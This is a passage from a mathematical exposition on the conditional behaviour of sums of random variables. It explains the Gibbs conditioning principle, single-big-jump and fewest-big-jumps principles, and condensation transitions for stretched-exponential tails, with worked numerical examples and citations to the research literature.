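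For Gaussian terms with a fixed sum, the error can be calculated directly. The joint law of k terms differs from that of independent tilted draws only in the variance of their subtotal, which is k(1 − k/n) instead of k. The maximum difference between the probabilities the two laws give any event is about 0.002 when k is 1% of n, 0.026 when it is 10%, and 0.17 when it is 50%. This difference doesn't go to zero as n grows if k remains a fixed fraction of n. *A Conditional limit theorem for independent random variables* (Rabenoro, 2018) accordingly treats k/n → 0 as a necessary condition for the principle.

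Longer blocks of terms need a different approximation. Biret and colleagues write the joint density of several terms as a product in which each term has its own tilt, adjusted to the average that the remaining terms must still reach. *Long runs under a conditional limit distribution* (2012) develops approximations for runs that contain a large share of the terms.

Even for one term, the principle is less informative about very rare values. With 100 exponential terms and a total of 200, the probability that a particular term exceeds 100 is about 1.6 × 10^−30. The tilted law gives about 1.9 × 10^−22, which is more than a hundred million times too high. Both numbers are so small that the difference barely affects the approximation's overall accuracy. The principle describes typical terms, and the largest term needs a separate calculation, such as the one for the 5.2% share.

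### Terms with different distributions

*Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (Cator and Ferrari, 2026) proves the principle for independent terms that can have different distributions, as an insurer's claims usually do. The terms take non-negative integer values, and each distribution must be *log-concave*, which means that the square of each value's probability is at least the product of the probabilities of its two neighbours. This is the integer version of the condition that f is convex in a density exp(−f(x)). Every term receives the same tilt t, chosen so that the expected sum of the tilted terms equals the required total.

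The same tilt can raise the means of different terms by different amounts. Suppose the number of claims in each region follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with its own mean. Tilting by t multiplies each mean by exp(t). If the national total is 20% above its expected value, each region's count is approximately Poisson with a mean 20% higher, so a region that expected 10 claims has 2 more on average and one that expected 1 has 0.2 more. The means of Gaussian terms shift in proportion to their variances, so a term with variance 4 accounts for four times as much of the excess as a term with variance 1.

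The proof uses a theorem of Efron rather than KL divergence. The theorem implies that when the sum of independent log-concave terms is larger, each term tends to be larger. The law of any fixed group of terms, given a sum above the threshold, therefore lies between two others: the law with a tilt slightly below t, conditioned on a sum below the threshold, and the law with a tilt slightly above t, conditioned on a sum above it. Under each tilt, the event being conditioned on has probability tending to 1, so the conditioning makes almost no difference. Letting both tilts approach t then shows that the limit is the law with tilt t.

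Cator and Ferrari also need a technical condition, which usually holds if the variance of the tilted sum grows without limit. They use Gaussian terms to show why the condition is needed. If the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they add up to 2. Conditioning on the sum of all the terms then halves the variance of the first term, while tilting leaves it at 1, so the principle fails even though tilting gives the right mean.

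The independence assumption is harder to drop. Suppose there is one chance in a million that some common cause doubles the mean of all 50 exponential claims from 1 to 2. If the claims average at least 2, the common cause is about 40 times as likely to be the explanation as a chance run of high claims with mean 1. We can't tell from the claims which explanation is correct, because an exponential law with mean 2 is a tilted version of one with mean 1, and once the sum is known, the terms have the same distribution in both cases. Zantedeschi (2025), in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*, extends the principle to *exchangeable* sequences, in which the order of the terms doesn't affect their joint probability but the terms can depend on a common unknown quantity.

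### Averages that no tilt can reach

The principle requires a tilted law with mean a, which does not exist for heavy-tailed terms when a is above their mean. Van Campenhout and Cover work out the case of the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The conditional density of one term, given any fixed average, converges to its original density as n grows.

Yu's first inequality leads to a similar conclusion for heavy-tailed terms that do have a mean. For any tail, D(Qₙ‖P) is at most −(1/n) · log P(S/n ≥ a), and for heavy tails this bound tends to zero. The conditional law of a single term therefore converges to its original law, even though its conditional mean is at least a for every n. Both can hold because the whole excess comes from a vanishing fraction of the terms, and a term chosen at random is almost certainly not one of them.

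This can also happen with light tails. In an earlier example, each term was the smaller of an exponential and a Pareto variable, and tilting couldn't raise its mean above 1.2. Conditional on the average being at least 2, the law of one term converges to the tilted law with mean 1.2. When the average is exactly 2, the remaining 0.8 per term, or 40% of the total, comes from a vanishing fraction of the terms. Physicists call it *condensation* when the excess collects in a single term, and Cator and Ferrari's technical condition is meant to rule this out.

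## The single-big-jump principle

The single-big-jump principle describes when and how a large excess collects in one heavy-tailed term. It starts from the defining property of subexponential distributions. If S is the sum of n independent, non-negative terms with such a distribution, then for a fixed n, as x grows,

P(S > x) ~ n · P(X > x),

where the symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The right-hand side is also the approximate probability that the largest term exceeds x, so the probability that the largest term exceeds x, given that the sum does, tends to 1.

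Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary call the idea folklore in *The principle of a single big jump* (2005) and state it rigorously. They list lognormal distributions, in which the variable's logarithm is Gaussian, among the subexponential ones.

### Two terms with a power-law tail

For two independent terms with tail x^(−α), the formula approximates P(X1 + X2 > x) by 2x^(−α). The larger term alone exceeds x with probability 2x^(−α) − x^(−2α), which is a lower bound on P(X1 + X2 > x).

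For the upper bound, choose a small fraction δ, such as 0.1. If the sum exceeds x, then at least one of two things must be true:

1. One term exceeds (1 − δ)x. The probability of this is at most 2 · ((1 − δ)x)^(−α).
2. Both terms exceed δx. If neither term is above (1 − δ)x, each has to supply more than the remaining δx. The probability of this is (δx)^(−2α).

Adding these probabilities and dividing by 2x^(−α) gives

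P(X1 + X2 > x) / (2x^(−α)) ≤ (1 − δ)^(−α) + ½ · δ^(−2α) · x^(−α).

For any fixed δ, the last term tends to 0 as x grows, because two fairly large values are much rarer than one very large value. We can make the first term as close to 1 as we like by choosing a small enough δ. The ratio therefore tends to 1.

With α = 3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 1.87 at x = 100 and 1.37 at x = 1,000. The true ratio is much closer to 1. If the minimum value is 1, it is about 1.05 at x = 100, because the smaller term is usually near its mean of 1.5 and the larger one only has to exceed about 98.5 for the sum to exceed 100.

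The same argument fails for exponential terms. If the terms have mean 1, lowering the required level from x to (1 − δ)x multiplies the probability by exp(δx), which grows without limit as x increases. The probability that two such terms both exceed x/2 is exp(−x), the same as the probability that a given one exceeds x. For the power law with α = 3, the probability that two terms both exceed 50 is 6.4 × 10^−11, while the probability that a given one exceeds 100 is 10^−6.

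### When the number of terms grows

The formula for fixed n doesn't specify how large x must be when there are many terms. A sum of 100 terms can exceed 150 just because its mean is 150. So from here on, x stands for the excess, S − nμ, where μ is the mean of one term.

Suppose the tail of each term is x^(−α) with α > 2, so its variance σ² is finite. If many terms share the excess, the Gaussian estimate of the probability of an excess above x is roughly exp(−x²/(2nσ²)). If one term jumps, the estimate is n · x^(−α), because any of the n terms could jump. The negative logarithm of the Gaussian estimate grows like x², while that of the jump estimate grows only like log x, so the jump becomes more likely when x is large enough.

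Setting the two estimates equal and taking logarithms gives

x²/(2nσ²) = α · log x − log n.

The solution is a little larger than √n, so log x is approximately ½ log n. The right-hand side is then (α/2 − 1) · log n, and the crossover is at

x ≈ √((α − 2) · σ² · n · log n).

The standard deviation of the sum is σ√n, so the crossover is about √((α − 2) · log n) standard deviations above the mean. This number rises very slowly with n, and also rises with α because a faster-falling tail makes jumps rarer.

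If each of 100 terms has tail x^(−3) and minimum value 1, its mean is 1.5 and its variance σ² is 0.75. The sum has mean 150 and standard deviation 8.7, and the formula gives a crossover at an excess of 18.6. The table uses the full Gaussian tail with this standard deviation. The exponential alone, which omits a prefactor as Cramér's theorem does, would give 10% instead of 1.6% at the crossover.

| Excess | Gaussian estimate | Jump estimate | Jump's share of the two combined |
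|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.2% | 3.0% | 42% |
| 18.6 | 1.6% | 1.6% | about half |
| 30 | 0.027% | 0.37% | 93% |
| 50 | 4 in a billion | 0.08% | over 99.99% |

These estimates are rough, and they overlap near the crossover. About a fifth of the variance of 0.75 comes from values above 18.6, so the Gaussian estimate already includes some of the effect of jumps. The jump estimate also treats the sum of the other 99 terms as fixed. If that sum is one standard deviation above its mean, a jump of about 21 is enough for an excess of 30, and a jump of 21 is 2.8 times as likely as one of 30. Averaging over the fluctuations in that sum raises the jump estimate at 30 from 0.37% to roughly 0.5%.

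For large n, the probability is approximately the sum of the two estimates. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, cite a 1979 theorem of S. V. Nagaev which shows that P(S − nμ ≥ x) is the Gaussian tail plus n · P(X > x), each multiplied by a factor that tends to 1. The theorem covers every excess x of at least √n, provided the terms have a finite moment of some order above 2.

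Berger and colleagues also calculate the crossover more precisely. Their correction involves log log n and a constant that depends on α and σ. The two parts nearly cancel for 100 terms with tail x^(−3), which is why the simple formula is accurate there. For a million terms, the simple formula gives an excess of about 3,220, while the two estimates become equal at about 3,530.

If the excess is proportional to n, the jump explanation applies for every α above 2 once n is large enough, because n grows faster than √(n log n). The probability that the average exceeds its mean by at least a is then approximately n · (an)^(−α), or a^(−α) · n^(1−α). With 500 terms, α = 3 and a = 1, this probability is about 4 in a million, compared with about 4 × 10^−69 for 500 exponential terms with mean 1.

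Since the probability falls as a power of n, we should divide its logarithm by log n instead of n to get a useful rate. Rhee, Blanchet and Zwart (2017), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Lévy Processes and Random Walks*, note that this rate is α − 1 for every positive a. Doubling the required excess divides the probability by 2^α but leaves the rate unchanged.

A similar calculation gives the probability that a running total ever reaches a high level. Suppose an insurer's total losses minus premiums fall by an average of a per claim. In Foss and colleagues' explanation of the classical result, the running total is typically near −na after n claims, so reaching y requires a jump of y + na. Adding the probabilities of such jumps over all n gives approximately (1/a) times the integral of the tail from y to infinity. With tail x^(−3) and a = 0.5, this is 1/y². The probability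 of ever reaching 100 is therefore about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million for a single jump above 100, because the jump can come at any of many claims.

### Two conditions for a single jump

Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2007), in *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality*, find how large the excess must be for the formula n · P(X > x) to hold for subexponential tails in general. They identify two conditions: many small steps must be unlikely to produce the excess, and the tail must be insensitive to the sum's ordinary fluctuations.

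Their proof chooses a cut-off h and separates outcomes by the number of terms above it:

1. Two or more terms exceed h. For a suitable cut-off, this adds a negligible amount to the probability, for much the same reason as in the two-term proof.
2. No term exceeds h. The terms are then bounded above, so the exponential bound from Cramér's theorem applies. Setting t = 1/h gives a bound of roughly exp(−x/h + nσ²/(2h²)). With h = nσ²/x, this becomes exp(−x²/(2nσ²)), the Gaussian estimate. The first condition requires it to be small compared with n · P(X > x).
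3. Exactly one term exceeds h. The other terms add up to their mean, give or take an ordinary fluctuation of order √n, so the large term has to exceed x give or take the same amount. The second condition says that P(X > x − √n) is close to P(X > x), so the fluctuation makes almost no difference and the probability is n · P(X > x).

For a power law, the ratio of P(X > x − √n) to P(X > x) is (1 − √n/x)^(−α), which tends to 1 whenever x grows faster than √n. Any excess large enough to satisfy the first condition therefore also satisfies the second, so the first determines the boundary. The formula holds uniformly for all excesses above √(t · σ² · n · log n), for any t greater than α − 2. For some tails between power laws and exponentials, the second condition is stricter.

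An exponential distribution with mean 1 never satisfies the second condition, because lowering the required level by √n multiplies the tail probability by exp(√n), however large x is. The ordinary fluctuations of the other terms would therefore always matter, even if one term jumped.

The second condition is met only gradually, even for power laws. With α = 3 and a million terms, the standard deviation of the sum is about 866. At the crossover near 3,530, lowering the required jump by one standard deviation still multiplies its probability by about 2.3. The formula is more accurate well above the crossover, where ordinary fluctuations are small compared with the jump.

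### The terms that do not jump

Under the Gibbs conditioning principle, an unusually high average tilts the distribution of every light-tailed term. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) prove in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* that subexponential terms behave very differently. If the excess is far enough into the single-jump range, removing the largest term leaves n − 1 terms that behave like independent draws from their original distribution.

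This holds for all n − 1 terms jointly. As n grows, the largest difference between the conditional law and the original law in the probability of any event involving these terms tends to zero. The Gibbs approximation, by contrast, holds jointly for only a vanishing fraction of the terms.

When a sum exceeds its mean by more than a large amount x, its largest term behaves like a single draw from the distribution of X given that X exceeds x, and is asymptotically independent of the other terms. Suppose the sum of 100 terms with tail x^(−3) exceeds its mean by more than 100. In this approximation, the largest term has a median of 126 and a mean of 150. The second-largest behaves like the largest of 99 ordinary draws, which has a median of about 5.2.

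Armendáriz and Loulakis give a short second proof of this result. It compares two ways of generating the n terms:

1. Draw all n terms from their original law, and keep only samples whose excess is above x. Relative to the original law, the density of a sample that we keep is 1/P(S − nμ > x).
2. Draw n terms from their original law, choose one position at random, and replace that term with a draw from the distribution above x. Relative to the original law, the density of a sample is now N/(n · P(X > x)), where N is the number of its terms above x.

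Deep in the single-jump range, P(S − nμ > x) and n · P(X > x) are nearly equal. The two densities therefore nearly agree on samples where S − nμ > x and exactly one term exceeds x. All other samples together have very little probability under either method, so the two laws are close.

When a sum of light-tailed terms exceeds a high threshold x, the overshoot is small. When the tail is a power law with exponent α, the average overshoot is proportional to x. If α = 3, the largest term averages 1.5 times x, so sums that exceed 1,000 average about 1,500.

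If we know the sum exactly, the largest term equals the sum minus the other terms, so it is no longer independent of them. When the variance is finite, the largest term's fluctuations are approximately Gaussian, with the ordinary standard deviation σ√n.

Near the crossover, a large excess may come from one big jump or from many small deviations. Berger and colleagues let s be the limit of n · P(X > x)/P(S − nμ ≥ x), which is the jump's share of the total probability. Given the large excess, the ratio of the largest term to the excess tends to 1 with probability s and to 0 with probability 1 − s. The probability that the largest term supplies an intermediate share of the excess, such as half, therefore tends to 0. With only 100 terms the distinction is less clear, because an ordinary largest value of 5.2 is already 28% of an excess of 18.6.

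Conditioning on an exact excess moves the crossover slightly higher, because a jump can take values across a range proportional to x, while a shared excess usually lies only slightly above the threshold. For the 100 terms, the Gaussian and single-jump explanations are about equally likely if the excess is at least 18.6. If it is exactly 18.6, the Gaussian explanation has about 1.8 times the density of the jump. Berger and colleagues show that this difference persists as n grows, so over some range of x, a jump is the likely cause of an excess of at least x but not of an excess of exactly x.

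An unexpectedly high average should therefore lead to different conclusions for light and heavy tails. Filiasi, Livan and colleagues (2012), in *On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions*, consider an observer who assumes that the terms are independent draws from a known distribution. If the tails are light, the observer should conclude that this distribution is wrong, because the whole sample looks as if it came from a tilted version of it. If the tails are heavy, all but one of the terms probably still follow the assumed distribution, and the observer should look for the exceptional term. Dependence between terms can make a large deviation less concentrated in a single term, as Filiasi and colleagues found for large moves in stock prices.

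### Infinite variance

As α decreases towards 2, the crossover moves closer to the ordinary fluctuations of the sum. At α = 2, as for the Pareto distribution with tail 1/x², the variance is infinite, so the formula for the crossover no longer applies. The sum still becomes Gaussian when suitably scaled, but its fluctuations before scaling are of order √(n log n) instead of √n.

Berger and colleagues find that the range of shared excesses is very narrow in this case, but does not disappear. For the tail 1/x², the crossover is at approximately

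x ≈ √(2 · n · log n · log log n).

This is √(2 · log log n) times the ordinary scale √(n log n). The factor is only about 2.3 for a million terms, and about 3.3 even for 10^100 terms. For α = 3 and a million terms, the simple formula gives a corresponding figure of 3.7 standard deviations.

For α below 2, the shared regime disappears. The sum's ordinary fluctuations are then of order n^(1/α) and no longer become Gaussian. If α is between 1 and 2, so the mean is finite, every excess much larger than n^(1/α) comes from a single jump. With α = 1.5 and 1,000 terms, this scale is 100. Berger and colleagues prove that this condition on the size of the excess is necessary as well as sufficient. If the excess is only comparable to the ordinary fluctuations, conditioning on it still affects the other terms.

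The approximation that adds the Gaussian and jump estimates can fail when moments barely exist. Berger and colleagues discuss a more general theorem by Rozovskii (1990), which gives the exact conditions for the approximation to hold, including some cases with infinite variance. They also construct distributions for which the approximation fails whatever scale we choose for the Gaussian. For the power-law tails considered here, the jump part is still n · P(X > x) at large excesses, but the part without a jump may need a more exact calculation that truncates the terms and tilts the truncated distribution.

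### Capped terms and the fewest sufficient jumps

Capping the terms has little effect if a single term can still be large enough to produce the whole excess. In the earlier example, 50 Pareto terms with tail 1/x² were capped at 1,000, and the excess in question was 100. The single-jump estimate of the probability is 50/100², or 0.5%, whereas Cramér's upper bound was 54%.

If the cap is lower than the required excess, several jumps are needed, as in the reinsurance example. In *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs*, Kerriou and Mörters (2022) study n terms with a power-law tail and a cap of n. They assume that α is greater than 1 and condition on an excess close to ρn, where ρ is not a whole number. If ρ lies between k − 1 and k, exactly k terms have values of order n, with probability tending to 1. Together these k terms account for the excess, and the other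 terms still average about μ.

Each additional jump makes the event much rarer. Rhee and colleagues prove this for power-law tails, including for events that depend on the whole path of a running total. If an event needs at least j jumps of order n, its probability is typically of order (n · P(X > n))^j. Their theorem requires the event to be bounded away from paths with fewer jumps. They also give a counterexample to the general large deviations principle when jumps can become arbitrarily small.

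For 100 terms with tail x^(−3), n · P(X > n) is 1 in 10,000. The probability of an excess above 150 is about 3 in 100,000, and a single jump is the likely cause. If we replace every value above 100 with 100, the same excess requires at least two jumps, and its probability falls to about 1 in 10 million. Three jumps could also produce it, but this is much less likely because it requires another rare term.

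The two jumps need not be equal. In the limiting calculation for an excess close to 150, one jump equals the cap of 100 nearly two thirds of the time, and the other is about 50. This happens because every value that would have exceeded 100 is now recorded as 100, and because a jump of 50 is much more common than one of 75.

Kerriou and Mörters apply their result to a random graph. Its points lie on a grid whose opposite sides are joined, and each point has an independent random radius with a heavy-tailed distribution. An arrow runs from each point to every other point within its radius. Adding up the arrows that leave each point, or those that arrive at each point, gives the total number of arrows.

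When the total number of arrows is unusually high, a small, fixed number of points send out nearly all of the excess, and each of them has arrows to a sizeable fraction of the graph. The excess in arriving arrows is spread widely, and no point receives arrows from more than a vanishing fraction of the others. The arriving counts, unlike the departing counts, are not independent, because one large radius adds an arrow to many points at once. The same excess can therefore be concentrated in a few terms or spread over many, depending on how we divide the total.

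## Stretched-exponential tails, where the two explanations compete

When a sum of power-law terms has a very large excess, the largest term usually supplies nearly all of it or almost none. Stretched exponentials, whose tails fall like exp(−x^α) with α between 0 and 1, also allow a mixed explanation, in which one term supplies most of the excess and the others supply the rest. This is because the probability of a large jump falls faster with its size under a stretched exponential than under a power law. With the power-law tail x^(−3), a jump above 1,500 is 3.4 times less likely than a jump above 1,000. With the tail exp(−√x), it is about 1,200 times less likely, so a large excess can be more likely to occur with a smaller jump and some contribution from the other terms.

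### The cost of a mixed explanation

Suppose n independent terms have variance σ² and their sum exceeds its mean by x. One term supplies j of this excess, and the others supply x − j. The jump has probability of roughly exp(−j^α). If the sum of the other terms is approximately Gaussian, the probability of their part is roughly exp(−(x − j)²/(2nσ²)). Multiplying the two gives exp(−cost), where the cost is

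j^α + (x − j)²/(2nσ²).

For a jump to compete with a shared excess, x^α and x²/n must be of similar size, which happens when x is of order n^(1/(2−α)). So let x = y · n^(1/(2−α)) and j = z · n^(1/(2−α)). Both parts of the cost then contain the same power of n, because 2/(2 − α) − 1 equals α/(2 − α). The cost becomes n^(α/(2−α)) · F(y, z), with

F(y, z) = z^α + (y − z)²/(2σ²).

When n is large, a small difference in F makes a large difference in probability, so when the excess occurs, z is almost always close to the value that minimizes F. The probability of the excess is roughly exp(−n^(α/(2−α)) · f(y)), where f(y) is the minimum of F over z between 0 and y. For α = 1/2, the relevant excesses are of order n^(2/3) and the exponent grows in size like n^(1/3).

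### Why the jump does not start small

Having no jump (z = 0) is always a local minimum of F, because the slope of z^α is infinite at z = 0. Near zero, increasing z lowers the Gaussian term by at most y/σ² per unit, while the z^α term rises much faster. The best jump therefore can't grow gradually from zero as y increases. But the slope of z^α falls as z grows, so for large enough y, F has a second local minimum at a positive z.

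At first this second minimum is higher than the one at zero. At a critical value of y the two are equal, and beyond it the jump is cheaper. The best z therefore leaps from zero to a positive value. The size of the leap follows from two equations:

1. At the second minimum, making the jump slightly larger costs as much as it saves, so αz^(α−1) = (y − z)/σ².
2. At the critical y, the mixed explanation costs the same as sharing the whole excess, so z^α + (y − z)²/(2σ²) = y²/(2σ²). Expanding the squares and dividing by z gives z^(α−1) = (2y − z)/(2σ²).
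3. Substituting this into the first equation gives α(2y − z)/2 = y − z, and therefore z/y = 2(1 − α)/(2 − α).

The jump's share of the excess at the transition depends only on α. It is about 95% for α = 0.1, 2/3 for α = 1/2 and about 18% for α = 0.9. The share approaches 100%, as it does for power laws, when α approaches 0 and the tail becomes heavier, and it approaches zero when α approaches 1, the border with the exponential distribution.

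The same equations give the size of the critical jump, z = (2(1 − α)σ²)^(1/(2−α)). The critical y is (2 − α)/(2(1 − α)) times this value.

The leap is called a *condensation transition* by analogy with a droplet forming in a vapour, where the jump is the droplet and the other terms are the remaining vapour. The transition is first-order, like the condensation of steam, because the size of the droplet and the slope of f both change abruptly.

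### One thousand terms with α = 1/2

Smith uses a symmetric example in which each term has density ¼ · exp(−√|x|), mean 0 and variance 120. The critical jump is z = 120^(2/3), or 24.33, and the critical excess is y = 36.49.

With 1,000 terms, n^(2/3) is 100, so the critical excess is about 3,650. One term supplies about 2,430 of it, and the other 999 supply about 1,220. The sum has a standard deviation of 346, so the total of the other terms is 3.5 standard deviations above its mean. To leading order, the jump has probability exp(−√2,433), or exp(−49.3), and the shared part has probability exp(−6.2). Their product is about exp(−55.5), or 8 × 10^−25, which is also the leading-order probability of sharing the entire excess among all 1,000 terms.

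| Excess | Cost if all terms share it | Lowest cost with a jump | Size of that jump | Left for the other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 37.5 | 48.1 | 1,390 | 1,610 |
| 3,400 | 48.2 | 52.9 | 2,090 | 1,310 |
| 3,649 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 2,430 | 1,220 |
| 4,200 | 73.5 | 60.7 | 3,130 | 1,070 |
| 10,000 | 416.7 | 98.5 | 9,380 | 620 |

The last column falls as the excess rises. The larger a jump already is, the less each additional unit reduces its probability in proportion. Once there is a jump, the most likely way to reach a larger excess is therefore for the jump to contribute more and the other terms less. The ordinary terms supply all 3,649 just below the transition but only a third of that just above it.

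At the transition, the probability also suddenly starts to fall more slowly as the excess grows. Raising the excess by 100 divides the probability by about 21 just below the transition, but by only 2.8 just above it.

Intermediate outcomes are unlikely at the transition. F has a local maximum between its two minima, at a largest term of about 326, and its value there is 8.6 higher than at either minimum. A largest term of that size is therefore roughly 5,000 times less likely than either of the two competing outcomes. With a million terms, the factor is more than 10^37.

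### Excesses proportional to the number of terms

If the average must exceed its mean by a fixed amount a > 0, the sum's excess is na and y equals a · n^((1−α)/(2−α)). As n grows, y increases without limit and eventually passes the critical value, so a single jump becomes the most likely explanation. The jump's share of the excess then tends to 1, and the probability is roughly exp(−(na)^α).

The number of terms this takes depends strongly on a. In the example with variance 120, the leading-order crossover is at n = 48,600/a³. For an average of 10, slightly less than the standard deviation of one term, the crossover is at about 49 terms. For an average of 1, it is at 48,600 terms, and with fewer terms the most likely explanation is that all the terms share the excess.

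Even when one term supplies nearly all of the excess, n · P(X > x) can be a poor estimate of the probability. The other terms still add about nσ²αx^(α−1), and the estimate is accurate only if this is small compared with the standard deviation of their sum, σ√n. The excess must therefore be large compared with n^(1/(2−2α)), a higher threshold than n^(1/(2−α)). *Singularity analysis for heavy-tailed random variables* (Ercolani, Jansen and Ueltschi, 2015) proves a version of this condition for integer-valued terms with a given exact sum. Denisov and colleagues' requirement that the tail be insensitive to ordinary fluctuations leads to the same threshold.

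When α = 1/2, n^(1/(2−2α)) equals n. If the excess is 10n in the symmetric example, the other terms together contribute about 1.7 standard deviations of their sum, however large n is, and the single-jump formula for the density is too low by a factor that tends to exp(1.5), or about 4.5. With the same excess, this factor grows with n when α is above 1/2, although the jump's share of the excess still tends to 1. When α is below 1/2, the factor tends to 1, so the single-jump formula becomes accurate.

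Ercolani and colleagues find a similar gap for probabilities proportional to exp(−(log x)^β) with β above 2, which fall faster than any power law but more slowly than any stretched exponential. A jump becomes the more likely explanation at an excess of order √(n · (log n)^β), but the simple formula holds only when the excess is large compared with √n · (log n)^(β−1).

### Proofs of the transition

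A. V. Nagaev proved precise results for stretched exponentials in the late 1960s, but his formula for the transition was not explicit. In *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables*, Brosset, Klein and colleagues (2021) derive an explicit rate with a shorter proof. They assume only that −log P(X > x) grows like a constant times x^α and that the lower tail has a finite moment of some order above 2.

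They divide the possible excesses into three ranges. When the excess is much larger than √n but much smaller than n^(1/(2−α)), the logarithm of the probability has its Gaussian value. When the excess is much larger than n^(1/(2−α)), the logarithm equals that of the probability of one jump, to leading order. When the excess is a fixed multiple of n^(1/(2−α)), their theorem gives the same minimum negative log-probability, and the same share for the jump at the transition, as the calculation above.

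The proof applies tilting only to terms below a cut-off, which Brosset and colleagues set at x^(1−α) for an excess of x. The tilt t must be about x/(nσ²) to account for the whole excess without a jump. At the transition, the product of the tilt and the cut-off stays bounded as n grows, so the tilting factor exp(tX) can't become very large for any term below the cut-off. They can therefore replace the factor with its quadratic approximation, which gives the Gaussian exponent for the probability. With 1,000 terms and an excess of 3,649 in the symmetric example, the cut-off is 60, the tilt is 0.030 and their product is 1.8. A cut-off at x itself would give a product of 111, which is too large for the approximation.

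The rate gives the probability of the excess, but not the distribution of the largest term given the excess. Jansen (2024), in *Large deviations for the maximum and reversed order statistics of Weibull-like variables*, finds the rate for each possible size of the largest term, given the exact sum of non-negative integer terms. At the transition and for some distance above it, this rate is F(y, z) minus its minimum over z. Above a second threshold, this formula fails for some intermediate sizes, because the most likely way to have a largest term of such a size then includes at least one more large term.

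In Jansen's formula, the second threshold is 3^((1−α)/(2−α)) times the first, or 1.44 times for α = 1/2. With variance 120, the second threshold is y = 52.6. A single jump is still the most likely outcome above this threshold. Second jumps affect only the probability of less likely outcomes, such as the largest term accounting for much less of the excess than usual.

These less likely outcomes matter in physical systems that have to pass through them. Jansen's motivation is the *zero-range process*, in which particles hop between n sites at rates that depend only on the number of particles at the site they leave. For suitable rates, the site totals are distributed in the long run like n stretched-exponential terms with a fixed sum. When there are enough particles, one site holds a condensate. If the excess starts out spread evenly over the sites, random hops must first build a cluster large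 enough to cross the barrier between the two minima. Jansen's result is meant to help answer the open question of how long this takes.

Chleboun and Grosskinsky studied a related process in which a condensate moves between sites. It can dissolve and re-form elsewhere, or a second condensate can grow beside it and absorb it. The second mechanism is the more likely of the two above a density given by similar formulas.

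### Large errors at finite n

The leading-order theory gives the correct exponent as n goes to infinity, but its probabilities can be badly wrong for any n likely to arise in practice. Smith computed exact distributions for 201 terms with α = 1/2 and found that, near the critical excess, the leading-order formula underestimated the probability by several orders of magnitude. He reports errors this large for n as large as 10,000. They affect events with probabilities of 10^−10 or more, which could occur in real data.

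His corrected formulas show where the error comes from. Near the critical excess of 3,649 in the example with 1,000 terms, the leading-order formula, with the Gaussian normalizing factor included, gives the sum a density of about 9 × 10^−28. The corrected density for the jump explanation is about 2.6 × 10^−22, nearly 300,000 times higher. Any of the 1,000 terms could be the one that jumps, which contributes a factor of 1,000. The jump can also differ from 2,433 by about 400 in either direction without becoming much less likely, and adding up these possibilities contributes another factor of about 1,000. The constant ¼ in the density reduces the total by a factor of four, and a correction for the non-Gaussian behaviour of the other terms raises it by about 15%. The usual single-jump formula, n times the density of one term, is also too low here, by a factor of about 180, because it assumes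 the jump supplies the whole excess.

The estimate for a shared excess needs a different correction, which depends on the *kurtosis* of each term. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it measures how much extreme values contribute to the spread. Each term in the example has a kurtosis of 25.2, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. At the critical excess with 1,000 terms, correcting for this difference multiplies the estimated density of a shared excess by exp(11.4), or about 90,000. The next correction divides the result by about 24.

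After both corrections, sharing is still much less likely than a jump at an excess of 3,649. By the corrected formulas, the two are equally likely at an excess of roughly 3,300, so the real crossover for 1,000 terms is about a tenth lower than leading-order theory predicts. Near the crossover, Smith adds the two densities, and the result agrees very well with his exact calculations for 201 terms.

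At the critical excess, the exponent of the kurtosis correction shrinks slowly, from 11.4 with 1,000 terms to 5.3 with 10,000 and 1.1 with a million. For symmetric terms with α above 2/3, this exponent grows with n instead, though more slowly than the leading exponent. If the terms can't be negative, their distribution is skewed and the threshold drops to α = 1/2. At α = 1/2, with density proportional to exp(−√x), the leading skewness correction at the critical excess is a factor of exp(22), or about 4 billion, for every n.

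Smith obtains these corrections from Cramér's theorem, even though its rate function is zero above the mean for heavy-tailed terms. All moments of a stretched exponential are finite, so he can still write down the power series for the rate function near the mean. The series doesn't converge, but for large n its first few terms are accurate for shared excesses. He argues that a shared excess depends on the ordinary range of each term in the sum, so truncating the distribution far out in the tail would barely change the probability of such an excess, and Cramér's theorem applies to the truncated distribution. Numerical checks support his argument, but it is not a full proof.

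Bassanoni and Hamdi (2026), in *Beyond the Big Jump*, start from the single-jump formula and correct it for a fixed n as x grows. If the other terms happen to add u, the jump needs to supply only x − u, and its density is higher by a factor of about exp(αx^(α−1) · u). Averaging this over one ordinary term of a symmetric distribution gives a factor of approximately

G(x) = 1 + ½ · σ²α²x^(2α−2),

with further corrections that matter at smaller x. There are n − 1 ordinary terms, so the corrected density is n times that of one term, multiplied by G(x)^(n−1). For the 1,000 terms with an excess of 10,000, G is 1.0015 and its 999th power is about 4.5, the factor already found for an excess of 10n.

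This series also diverges, so for each x Bassanoni and Hamdi stop at the smallest correction, after which the corrections start to grow. In simulations of 30 terms with α equal to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the result was accurate well into the region between where the Gaussian and single-jump formulas apply. They needed more corrections at 0.9, because the single-jump formula becomes accurate very slowly when α is close to 1. They also treat random walks with a random number of steps, for which the expected number of steps replaces n to leading order.

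### Sums of vectors

A rare event may involve several sums at once, as when an insurer has unusually large losses from both storms and floods. Each term is then a vector with k components, and the rare event is that every component of the sum far exceeds its mean. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* proves that at most k jumps are typically responsible when the excesses are large compared with n^(1/(2−α)). There may be fewer because one vector can supply the excess in several components.

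The number of jumps depends on how often large values occur together. In one of the paper's examples, each vector has two components, the absolute values of two correlated Gaussian variables raised to a power q above 2. These have stretched-exponential tails with α = 2/q. If the required excesses are equal and the correlation is ρ, the negative log-probability of a single vector that is large in both components is, to leading order, 1/(1 + |ρ|) times that of two separate jumps. At a correlation of 0.5, it is a third smaller, so the single vector is more likely. If large values rarely occur together, two separate jumps can be more likely. The rate function is concave in one dimension but not always for vectors, and nobody has yet found the rate when the excesses are of order n^(1/(2−α)).

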